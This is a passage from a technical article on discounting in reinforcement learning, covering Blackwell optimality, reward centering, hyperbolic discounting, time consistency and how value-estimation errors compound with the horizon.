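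An undiscounted learner was never among the best, even though it was trained to optimise exactly the total that the experiment measured. These results therefore partly reflect how hard it is to learn with a given γ, not only which behaviour that γ favours.

### Blackwell optimality

Since there are finitely many switches, there is a last one, and the same choices stay optimal for every discount factor between it and 1. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, and Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one.

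Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear equations with γ in their coefficients, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and states, so one of these points below 1 is the closest to 1. Between that point and 1, the ranking of policies in each state does not change, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is optimal at all of them.

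In state A of the two-state example, the value of investing minus the value of resting is (1.9γ − 1)/((1−γ)(1+0.1γ)). This difference is zero only at γ = 10/19 and positive for every γ between 10/19 and 1, so always investing is Blackwell optimal.

To find a Blackwell optimal policy with an ordinary discounted method, one has to know how close to 1 is close enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every discounted optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. They point out that this can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once between three actions:

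| Action | Return | Where it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | everywhere |
| Second | 6γ − 8γ² | at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2 |
| Third | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | at γ = 3/4 only |

The first action is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upward, but the third action ties with it at exactly γ = 3/4. A program that solves the problem at 3/4 might therefore return the third action, which is worse than the first at every higher γ. This makes the Blackwell discount factor 3/4 rather than 1/2. In the two-state example, the Blackwell discount factor and the γ from which the best action stays optimal are both 10/19.

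Researchers have also derived upper bounds on the threshold that depend only on the size of the MDP and the numbers in it. For the two-state example, Grand-Clément and Petrik's general formula guarantees a Blackwell optimal policy once γ is within about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ of 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bound to 240/241, or about 0.996, by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. The example's true threshold is still far lower, because a general formula has to cover the worst MDP with numbers of that size.

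Some MDPs require a γ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one, described here with ten states in a chain. In the first state, the agent can stay and receive no reward, or take an action that gives a reward of 1. Each time it takes this action, it has a 1/10 chance of moving to the next state. From each later state, it moves one state further with probability 1/10 and otherwise returns to the start. After nine such moves in a row, it is stuck in the last state and receives a reward of −1 on every step forever.

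Each attempt therefore has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a permanent loss roughly equal to the effective horizon. An agent declines the payment only if its effective horizon is longer than about a billion steps. Each additional state in the chain makes the required horizon ten times longer.

So no γ below 1 is high enough for every MDP. But for any finite set of MDPs, the largest of their Blackwell discount factors is enough. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact for language models. A learner doesn't know its environment, though, so it can't calculate the threshold in advance.

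### The average reward inside a discounted value

A Blackwell optimal policy also earns the highest average reward per step. In the two-state example, an agent that always invests spends 10/11 of its time in B, so its average is 20/11, or about 1.82, compared with 1 for resting. But a policy with the highest average isn't always Blackwell optimal. An agent that rests for 1,000 steps and then always invests also averages 20/11 in the long run, although it gives up more than 800 in reward. This loss doesn't affect the average because it is finite, but it lowers the agent's discounted value at every γ close to 1.

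The connection between the two criteria comes from an approximation that also goes back to Blackwell's 1962 paper:

V(s) ≈ g/(1−γ) + h(s).

Here g is the policy's average reward and h is the relative value from the undiscounted Bellman equation. The relative value h(s) is the sum, over all steps, of the expected reward minus g when the agent starts in s. If the agent starts in A and always invests, its expected rewards are 0, 2, 1.8, 1.82 and so on. Subtracting g = 20/11 from each and summing gives h(A) ≈ −1.65. The same calculation for B gives h(B) ≈ 0.17. The error in the approximation shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

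| γ | g/(1−γ) | V(A) | V(B) | V(A) − g/(1−γ) | V(B) − g/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.18 | 16.51 | 18.35 | −1.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 181.82 | 180.16 | 181.98 | −1.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 1,818.18 | 1,816.53 | 1,818.35 | −1.65 | 0.17 |

The formula explains why average reward decides between policies as γ approaches 1. The g term grows without limit while h stays put, so even a small advantage in g eventually outweighs any head start. (The formula in this form assumes that a policy has the same long-run average from every starting state.)

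It also explains why learning gets harder as γ approaches 1. The g term is the same in both states, so it doesn't affect the choice of action, but it makes up nearly all of the value. At γ = 0.9, investing in A is worth 0.65 more than resting once, which is about 4% of the value of 16.5. At γ = 0.999, the difference is 0.82 on a value of 1,817, or less than 0.05%. A learner whose estimates are off by 1% could usually make the right choice at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.999.

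Reward centering removes the common term. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep a running estimate of the average reward, r̄, and subtract it from each reward in the usual update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)).

If r̄ is correct, the agent's learned values consist only of the last two columns of the table. A test of this used Q-learning on a queueing task, in which the agent decides whether to accept incoming jobs, with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8, based on how many servers are free. Without centering, the typical size of the learned values rose from 27 at γ = 0.9 to 268 at 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999. With centering, it stayed at about 0.5 or below.

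Performance got worse at high γ without centering, but not with it. This may be because the learner without centering was still approaching the common term when training ended. Going by the pattern at lower γ, the figure of 1,434 should have been nearly 2,700, so the learner had probably spent all of its training moving towards that term and got only about halfway.

Centering also protects against arbitrary shifts in rewards. Adding 8 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but at γ = 0.999 it adds 8,000 to every value. Naik and colleagues found that such shifts greatly changed the learning speed of ordinary Q-learning but made little difference with centering.

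The method doesn't carry over to tasks that end. If an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal. The running average is also wrong when the agent explores with one policy while learning about another, because it averages the exploring policy's rewards. An error of k in r̄ shifts every value by k/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues reduce this error by updating r̄ with the temporal-difference error, the same bracketed term that updates V.

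Later tests broadly support centering, although it evidently doesn't remove every difficulty of a long horizon. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average improvements of about 9% to 158% in simulated-robot tasks, depending on the algorithm. According to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a simple running average can work as well as the more elaborate version, but performance still declines in some tasks at large γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) argues that the elaborate version can become unstable in deep reinforcement learning and proposes a different way of computing the error.

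### Whether γ belongs in the objective of an endless task

If average reward decides in the limit, one could drop the discount from the objective. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, for continuing tasks, which have no end, when the agent uses function approximation, meaning a neural network or other compact formula instead of a table with an entry for every state.

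Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one that is best in every state at once. If a network cannot represent that policy, the definition may not pick out a best policy among those the network can represent.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between rooms X and Y whatever it does, and its network can't tell the rooms apart, so it has to press the same button in both. The left button pays 1 in X and nothing in Y. The right button pays nothing in X and 1.04 in Y. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

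| Policy | Value in X | Value in Y | Average of the two | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 4.93 | 5.47 | 5.20 | 0.52 |

Left is better for an agent that starts in X and right is better for one that starts in Y, so neither policy is best in every state. Ranking them requires a single number per policy, and a natural candidate is the average of the discounted values, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. In this example the agent spends half its time in each room, and "always right" has the higher average, 5.20 to 5.00.

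But these numbers are just the average rewards multiplied by 10, the effective horizon. The same relationship holds whenever the starting state is drawn according to how often the policy visits each state in the long run. The state on every later step then has the same distribution, so the expected reward on every step is the average reward g, and the discounted sum is g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ). Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Even an agent with γ = 0, which values only the immediate reward, would rank policies by average reward under this objective.

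The two-state example, where an agent with γ = 0.5 prefers to rest, doesn't contradict this, because the two calculations use different starting states. At this discount factor, the weighted average value is 3.64 for investing and 2 for resting. The figure for investing is higher because it includes the time an investing agent spends in B. An agent now in A doesn't have the income from B yet. Investing is worth 1.90 to it and resting is worth 2, so it rests.

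Q-learning and similar methods compare actions from the current state, so γ still changes what they do. Naik and colleagues make this point with an MDP in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives a reward of 2 after a delay. Their equivalence therefore doesn't mean a designer can pick any γ and get the policy with the highest average reward.

The argument also depends on rejecting another objective, the discounted value from the state where the agent starts. This objective gives every policy a single score, even with a network. Naik and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to the early part of an endless life and to states that the agent may never see again. The objection is reasonable if the designer cares equally about all periods. If the designer values early rewards more, the start-state objective expresses that preference, and maximising it is an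 ordinary optimisation problem. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a general statement, although it is right about the usual every-state definition.

Letting γ approach 1 solves the problem in theory, since a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ above some threshold, also maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues point out that in practice the threshold depends on an unknown environment and most algorithms become less stable as γ rises. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that a high γ works best when the values of different actions are far apart, and that function approximation may fail when these gaps collapse over long horizons. Reward centering, which Naik and Sutton later developed with other colleagues, keeps the discount and reduces some of the instability at high γ.

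### When waiting always looks better

Average reward ignores any one-off reward. Adding up rewards without a discount does count it, but then there may be no best policy.

In an example from Hutter, an agent can wait or stop at each step. Waiting gives no reward, and stopping at step t gives a single, final reward of t/(t+1), which is 0.5 at step 1, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.99 at step 99. Without a discount, it is always better to wait one more step. But an agent that follows this reasoning forever never stops and gets nothing, which Hutter sums up as "Immortal agents are lazy". Every policy that eventually stops after step 0 does better, but none of them is the best.

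With a discount, stopping at step t is worth γᵗ × t/(t+1). At γ = 0.9 the first few values are:

| Stop at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| Discounted value | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.492 |

The best choice is to stop at step 3. More generally, waiting from step t to step t+1 is worthwhile when γ(t+1)/(t+2) is larger than t/(t+1). This rearranges to (t+1)² < 1/(1−γ), where the right-hand side is the agent's effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the agent is indifferent between stopping at step 9 and at step 10, and at γ = 0.999 it stops at step 31.

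Every γ below 1 thus has an optimal stopping time, but no stopping time is optimal for all γ close to 1, so there is no Blackwell optimal policy. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policies approach the policy that never stops, which is the worst of all.

Cutting off the future at a fixed distance doesn't help either. Hutter considers an agent that always maximises its total reward over the current step and the next one. At every step, waiting now and stopping next pays more than stopping now, so the agent plans to stop on the next step. When that step arrives, the window has moved along and the same comparison tells it to wait again. It never carries out its plan. An agent with a constant γ doesn't change its mind in this way, because the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they get closer. (Many non-geometric discounts lack this property.)

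Blackwell's theorem covers only finite MDPs, so the example doesn't contradict it. Here the payment depends on how many steps have passed, so there are infinitely many states and stopping times, and the optimal policy may keep switching as the discount factor approaches 1. If the payment stops growing at step 100, the number of states becomes finite and a Blackwell optimal policy exists, which is to stop at step 100. But an agent only waits that long if its effective horizon exceeds 100² steps, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.9999. Without discounting, the agent would be indifferent between stopping at step 100 and stopping at any later step.

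## Discounting as the chance that the future does not arrive

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to all rewards, however late, but its run has a 10% chance of ending after each step. This agent makes the same choices as one that runs forever and discounts with γ = 0.9.

To prove this, let rₜ be the reward that the agent would get on step t if the run lasted that long. The run reaches step t only if it continues t times in a row, which has probability γᵗ. As long as the chance of ending doesn't depend on states, actions or rewards, step t adds γᵗ × E[rₜ] to the expected total. Adding up all the steps gives

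expected total = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + … = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The left side is the undiscounted total of a run that can end, and the right side is the discounted return of a run that can't. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states the equality for every policy, state and first action, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order.

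In the two-state example, always investing is worth 16.51 at γ = 0.9. This is also the average total that an investing agent would collect if every step had a 10% chance of being the last. The agent would then last 1/(1−γ) = 10 steps on average, so the effective horizon equals its expected lifetime.

However, only the averages match. With a reward of 1 on every step, the discounted return is exactly 10. Among runs that can end at random, 10% have a total reward of 1 and about 12% have a total above 20. A risk-averse agent would not treat the two as equivalent.

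### Risks that the agent can change

The proof assumes that the risk is the same on every step and that the agent can't influence it. Suppose a machine earns 2 per step at high speed, with a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each step. At low speed it earns 1.5, with a 2% chance. The expected totals are 2/0.1 = 20 at high speed and 1.5/0.02 = 75 at low speed.

If the designer leaves the breakdowns out of the model and represents them by a single γ, the values become 2/(1−γ) and 1.5/(1−γ). High speed now looks better at every γ. The agent also has no reason to maintain the machine, because nothing it does can change γ.

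The breakdown therefore belongs in the transition probabilities, as a move to a state with no further rewards. The Bellman equations are then V = 2 + 0.9V for high speed and V = 1.5 + 0.98V for low speed, which give the correct values of 20 and 75. Any additional discount factor γ should cover only other risks, such as a power cut, or the agent will count breakdowns twice.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. Its equivalence between random episode lengths and discounting covers cases like a website visit, if the visit's length follows a distribution that the website's choices don't affect, but not a robot whose episode ends when it finishes its task, because a better policy finishes sooner.

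### When the risk is unknown

A risk that varies over time still produces a discount if the agent can't influence it. A reward at step t is then weighted by the probability that the run lasts until step t, which need not equal γᵗ. The weight can also differ from γᵗ when the risk is constant but the agent doesn't know its size.

Suppose the chance of surviving each step is either 0.9 or 0.99, with equal probability. The weight on a reward at step t is then the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.99ᵗ.

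| Step | Weight | Implied discount for the next step | Chance that survival is 0.99, if the run is still going | Weight at a constant 0.945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.945 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.965 | 72% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.978 | 87% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.989 | 99% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.990 | practically 100% | 0.003 |

The implied discount factor rises because a run that has lasted a long time is probably one of the safer ones. By step 100, nearly all of the weight comes from the possibility that the survival chance is 0.99. An agent that used the average survival chance of 0.945 as its γ would undervalue a reward at that step by a factor of more than 50.

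In 1998, Peter Sozou worked out what happens with a continuous range of possible risks. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that the chance of surviving until t is e^(−λt). If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight at t is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting. The discount factor falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly this way. Other beliefs about the hazard lead to other discount curves.

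Hyperbolic weights decline so slowly that their sum is infinite. A reward of 1 on every step forever would still have infinite value, which is one of the problems discounting is supposed to solve. Mandal and colleagues therefore exclude these weights from their analysis, but they allow 1/hᵖ, where h is the step number and p is any power above 1, such as 1/h².

### Time consistency

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or a reward of 15 on day 12, and each day it weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t).

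| Seen from | 10 on day 10, hyperbolic | 15 on day 12, hyperbolic | 10 on day 10, γ = 0.9 | 15 on day 12, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| Day 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.15 |

The hyperbolic agent at first plans to wait for the reward of 15, but on day 7 it is indifferent, and on day 10 it takes the reward of 10. The agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 1.5γ² = 1.215 times the earlier one on every day, so it carries out its plan.

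A discount is time consistent if an agent that uses it never wants to change its plan just because time has passed. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent would give up to 0.24 of immediate reward to bind itself to waiting. People also bind themselves, and the economist Robert Strotz gives the example of people saving for Christmas who put the money in an account they can't easily draw on.

Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent discounting that depends solely on the delay. Let w(t) be the weight at delay t, and compare rewards on days t and t+1. The later reward's weight relative to the earlier one is w(t+1)/w(t) when judged on day 0 and w(1)/w(0) when judged on day t. If these ratios differ, the agent will rank some pair of rewards one way on day 0 and the other way on day t. A consistent agent needs the ratios to be equal for every t, so each extra day of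 delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends the result to agents whose discount can change with age. An agent is consistent exactly when its weights at any age are proportional to the weights it gave the same dates at the start. This allows other shapes if the weights are attached to dates instead of delays. For example, an agent could give full weight to rewards before step 1,000 and none to rewards after it.

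Another consistent choice gives a reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). Hutter calculates that at step k, half of the remaining weight lies beyond the next k steps. By this measure, the agent looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000, yet it never revises a plan.

An agent that knows its discount is inconsistent can plan around its own future choices. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game in which a different player chooses at each step. The agent described earlier can stop at step t for a reward of t/(t+1), but it waits forever because it only counts rewards on the current step and the next. In the game, one equilibrium is to stop on even steps and wait on odd ones. On an even step, the agent stops because it expects to wait on the next step. On an odd step, it waits because it expects to stop on the next step for a slightly larger reward. Stopping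 on odd steps and waiting on even ones is also an equilibrium. Starting from step 1, the first equilibrium gives a reward of 2/3 and the second gives 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounts.

The two prove that an agent's loss from changing plans, judged by its original weights, can't be much larger than the sum of the changes in its weights. Small changes, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, therefore don't cause serious trouble.

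Uncertainty about the hazard produces hyperbolic weights, but it explains preference reversals only if the agent ignores what it learns as the reward survives. On day 10, an agent that updates its beliefs knows that the reward has lasted ten days. The reward's chance of lasting two more is (1/13)/(1/11), or about 0.85, so the 15 is worth 12.7 and the agent keeps waiting. The reversal in the table came from restarting the weights at 1/(1+t) on day 10, as if the last ten days had given no information about the risk.

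Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object to using Sozou's model to explain reversals. They say it predicts the opposite, since an agent should become more patient as it survives. That is right if each reward faces its own risk at the same unknown rate, because seeing both survive is extra evidence of safety. If a single event would cancel both rewards, the agent's preference between them doesn't change, so neither case produces a reversal.

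Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, in which rewards can arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch one of two bushes. The blackberries have more calories than the raspberries but will probably ripen later, and either could ripen ahead of time. As days pass without either ripening, both prospects lose value, but the blackberries lose more because the early reward would have been bigger. At some point the bird does better by switching to the raspberries, and this reversal is a sensible response to new information.

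### Whether γ belongs to the task

The survival interpretation makes γ something one can check. If a process really has a 1% chance of ending on each step, and nothing the agent does affects this, then 0.99 is the correct γ for maximising the expected total. Many simulated-robot tasks have no such risk, so the usual γ of 0.99 must express either a preference for early rewards or a choice that makes learning easier. (A lower γ can help when data is scarce, for example.)

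Economists have tried to derive discounting from requirements on rational preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Tjalling Koopmans with the first such derivation, in 1960. Koopmans's best-known requirement is stationarity. If two plans have the same first outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which plan is better. Together with his other assumptions, this implies a constant discount factor. Pitis notes that most work in this tradition assumed outcomes without randomness, and much of it was about streams of income or consumption.

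Pitis looks for requirements that suit an agent acting under uncertainty and arrives at seven axioms. Four are the standard ones behind expected utility. The others say that:

- actions the agent could never get to take don't matter
- the agent ranks plans for the future in the same way before and after taking an action
- what happens after n steps matters less and less as n grows.

The result is a Bellman equation with a discount that can vary:

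U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′)].

This comes from comparing the agent's utilities for later plans just before and just after it takes a given action in a given state. Both utilities must rank all gambles over those plans the same way. Under expected utility, this is only possible if the utility before the action is a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility after it. The constant is the reward R(s, a), and the multiple is the discount Γ(s, a). The argument does not require the discount to be the same for every state and action.

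An MDP with a constant γ satisfies the seven axioms, but so do some preferences that no constant γ can represent. In an example by Pitis, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb up. Staying on the low, middle or high path has a utility of 100, 0 or 50, and routes that switch paths have their own utilities. If a three-state MDP with γ = 0.9 matches the utilities of the best routes, it assigns −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle path, which reverses the agent's preference between them. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs for every γ below 1.

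The discount Γ(s, a) can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier authors ruled this out because an agent that repeated such an action any number of times before a fixed future would have utility that grows without limit. Pitis replies that many such repetitions are impossible, so the agent needs no preferences about them. A chess player, for example, can't make the same pawn move over and over.

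These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. They make discounting part of the agent's preferences, but they don't single out a constant γ. They also rule out the hyperbolic agent by assumption, because the second of the three additional axioms is a form of time consistency. Someone who thinks reversals can be rational has no reason to accept that axiom.

Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the agent's truly best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. The formula is R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility under the best policy. In principle, a designer could therefore pick γ for convenience and adjust the rewards to fit, but finding U* requires already having solved the problem. The values are also guaranteed to be correct only when the agent follows the best policy from the next step on, so worse policies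 can still be ranked in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. If a designer changes γ for convenience after writing the reward function and keeps the same rewards, the best policy may no longer be optimal or have the correct value.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that a separate discount could be omitted, since the environment's rewards and probabilities can express both impatience and risk. They find this elegant but note that an explicit discount lets the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

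### Learning with several discount factors at once

Whatever the right weights are, geometric ones are by far the easiest to learn with. For arbitrary weights 1, w₁, w₂, …, taking out w₁ gives

r₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + … = r₀ + w₁(r₁ + (w₂/w₁)r₂ + (w₃/w₁)r₃ + …).

With geometric weights, w₂/w₁ equals w₁, so the bracket is the same kind of return as the one on the left. With hyperbolic weights 1/(1+t), the successive discounts are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The bracket is then a return with different weights, so it needs its own value function, as does the bracket inside it. Mandal and colleagues handle general weights by keeping a separate table of Q-values for each step up to a cut-off. The best action can then depend on how many steps have passed.

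Fedus and colleagues avoid the chain of different equations by averaging. For any t,

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t),

so hyperbolic weights are the average of the geometric weights for all γ between 0 and 1. An agent can learn Q-values for many discount factors side by side, each with an ordinary Bellman equation, and average them to get hyperbolic Q-values. This is exact for a fixed policy and infinitely many discount factors. In practice they use a limited number and cap the highest one, because learning can become unstable near 1. The cap mainly affects distant rewards, since more than 99% of the hyperbolic weight at step 100 comes from discount factors above 0.95.

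They tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end. Each episode has its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, so the true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). When the agent assumed the correct hazard distribution, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single γ tested, which was 0.975. With that γ, the agent picked the correct path but misjudged the values of the others. For example, it would value a path of 100 steps at 0.80, when the true value is 1.67.

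The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends heavily on knowing the hazard distribution. When the agent assumed double the true mean hazard, its error rose to 0.493, slightly lower than that of the best single γ. When it assumed half the true mean, its error was 0.814, clearly higher than that of the best single γ. When the true hazard was uniformly distributed instead, the agent's error was 0.235, slightly lower than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even with a wrong prior, but the best single γ was more accurate when the agent assumed half the true hazard.

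"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" reports that adding its method to Rainbow, an established learning algorithm, improved results in 14 of 19 Atari games. A version that learned the same range of Q-values but acted on a single γ did nearly as well, so the benefit came mostly from learning about several horizons, not from acting on hyperbolic values. This makes sense, since Atari games have little of the hidden, varying risk that would make hyperbolic values correct.

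Several discount factors also recover information that a single value loses. The three futures that are all worth 10 at γ = 0.9 (a steady 1, a single 28.7 in ten steps and a one-in-ten chance of 100 right away) are worth 100, 26 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, point out that with enough discount factors, one can work backwards from the values to the expected reward at each future time. (The gamble would still look the same as a certain 10 right away, because the values are averages.)

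In their study, published in *Nature*, they looked for such a range of discount factors in mice. Dopamine neurons appear to signal the temporal-difference error, the gap between what an animal expected and what it now expects. The team trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and analysed 50 dopamine neurons. A neuron that discounts steeply should respond much less to the odours that predict a long wait, so the team could estimate its discount factor from how much its response fell as the predicted wait grew.

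The estimated discount factors differed widely between neurons. An exponential curve fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one, as one would expect if hyperbolic behaviour comes from combining many geometric discounts. Masset and colleagues could also reconstruct when the water was due from the combined responses, and did so better than with a model in which all neurons shared one discount factor. The differences don't seem to be noise, since a neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in a second one.

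*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found a similar range of time horizons in rats across the striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine signals. Horizons were longest in the ventral striatum and shortest in the dorsolateral striatum.

The odour task shows that mice have the ingredients for hyperbolic discounting, but not that they combine them that way when they choose, because the mice only had to wait for water and never chose between a small early reward and a large late one.

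## How errors in far-future value build up

Even with the right discount factor, an agent can misjudge the distant future, because it works from estimated rewards, estimated transitions and its own earlier value estimates. Small errors in any of these add up over future steps. A higher γ gives later steps more weight, so the same error per step can produce a larger error in the total value.

### Errors that repeat on every step

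If an agent's estimate of the reward is off by at most ε in every state, its estimate of the return is off by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second, and so on:

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

An error of ε in the reward at every step can change the discounted return by up to ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. Errors build up this way only if they persist, because fresh noise that averages to zero leaves the expected return unchanged.

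The errors must also have the same sign to reach the full bound. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, an always-investing agent that starts in A spends an expected 1.74 discounted steps in A and 8.26 in B. If it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in both states, its value for A is 0.174 + 0.826 = 1 too high, which is exactly ε/(1−γ). If it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in A and underestimates it by 0.1 in B, the errors partly cancel and its value for A is 0.65 too low.

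A learner can check its value estimates without access to the true values by testing whether they satisfy the Bellman equation. The difference between the two sides of the equation is called the Bellman residual. Suppose the residual is at most ε in every state, and let d be the largest gap between the estimates and the true values. By the contraction property, one sweep shrinks this gap to at most γd. The sweep also moves each estimate by at most ε, so d ≤ γd + ε, which again gives d ≤ ε/(1−γ).

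For example, the true value of always resting at γ = 0.9 is 10. If the agent's estimate is 10.5, the right-hand side of the equation is 1 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 10.45. The residual is 0.05 in size, although the estimate is off by 0.5. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 100, and an estimate of 105 has the same residual, although it is off by 5.

A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found that the residual is only weakly related to the value error, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. They also note that with limited data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation exactly. If an agent has seen the step from A to B but nothing that happens in B, it can give B any value x and A the value γx, and the residual will be zero.

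A large value error isn't always harmful, though. Take two sets of estimates for always investing at γ = 0.99:

- The first is 5 too high in both states. Its residual is 0.05, and the agent still invests, because the difference between the two values is correct.
- The second is only 1 too high in A and 1 too low in B. Its residual is 1.99 in A, and an agent that acts on it rests, because B now looks slightly worse than A.

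The second set has the smaller value error but leads to the wrong choice, and here the residual does give a warning.

### From wrong values to wrong choices

Value iteration with a neural network usually introduces some error in each sweep, because the network can't fit the new values exactly. If this fitting error is at most ε in every state, each sweep multiplies the error from earlier sweeps by at most γ and adds at most ε. After many sweeps, the values can be off by up to e = ε/(1−γ).

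The agent then chooses the action that looks best. The value of the best action's next state may be e too low, and the value of a worse action's next state e too high. The agent can therefore prefer an action that is up to 2γe worse. If it makes such a mistake on every step, it loses up to 2γe/(1−γ), and substituting for e gives

2γε/(1−γ)².

The horizon now enters the bound twice, once because errors build up in the values and once because the agent repeats its mistakes. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, 198 at γ = 0.99 and about 20,000 at γ = 0.999. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent can lose at most 10, 100 and 1,000 respectively at these discount factors, so the bound is useless at γ = 0.99, where it exceeds the largest possible loss.

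The bound can't be improved without further assumptions or a different algorithm. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give an example where value iteration reaches it. An agent on an endless ladder can either climb down one rung without penalty or stay and receive a penalty. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the penalty is close to 0.18 per step high up the ladder. The best policy is always to climb down, so the true value of every rung is 0.

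In each sweep, the algorithm makes an error of −0.01 on one rung and +0.01 on the rung above. The next sweep makes the same errors one rung higher. Over many sweeps, the errors build up to about −0.1 and +0.1. On the upper of the two rungs, climbing down then looks worth 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, and staying looks worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. If the agent breaks this tie by staying, it stays forever and loses 0.18/(1−0.9) = 1.8, which is the full bound.

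The policy from each sweep makes its mistake on a different rung. Scherrer and Lesner therefore suggest cycling through the policies from all sweeps, newest first, instead of using only the last one. The agent then stays once, loses 0.18, and climbs down under the next policy. This lowers the general bound to 2γε/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 is about 2 instead of 198. But the agent has to store its old policies and switch policies at every step, even though a single fixed policy would be optimal if the agent could find it.

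### Errors in a learned model

An agent may also learn a model of the environment and calculate values from that. The standard bound for this case is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and the probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε_T in total, any policy's value in the model is off by at most

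ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

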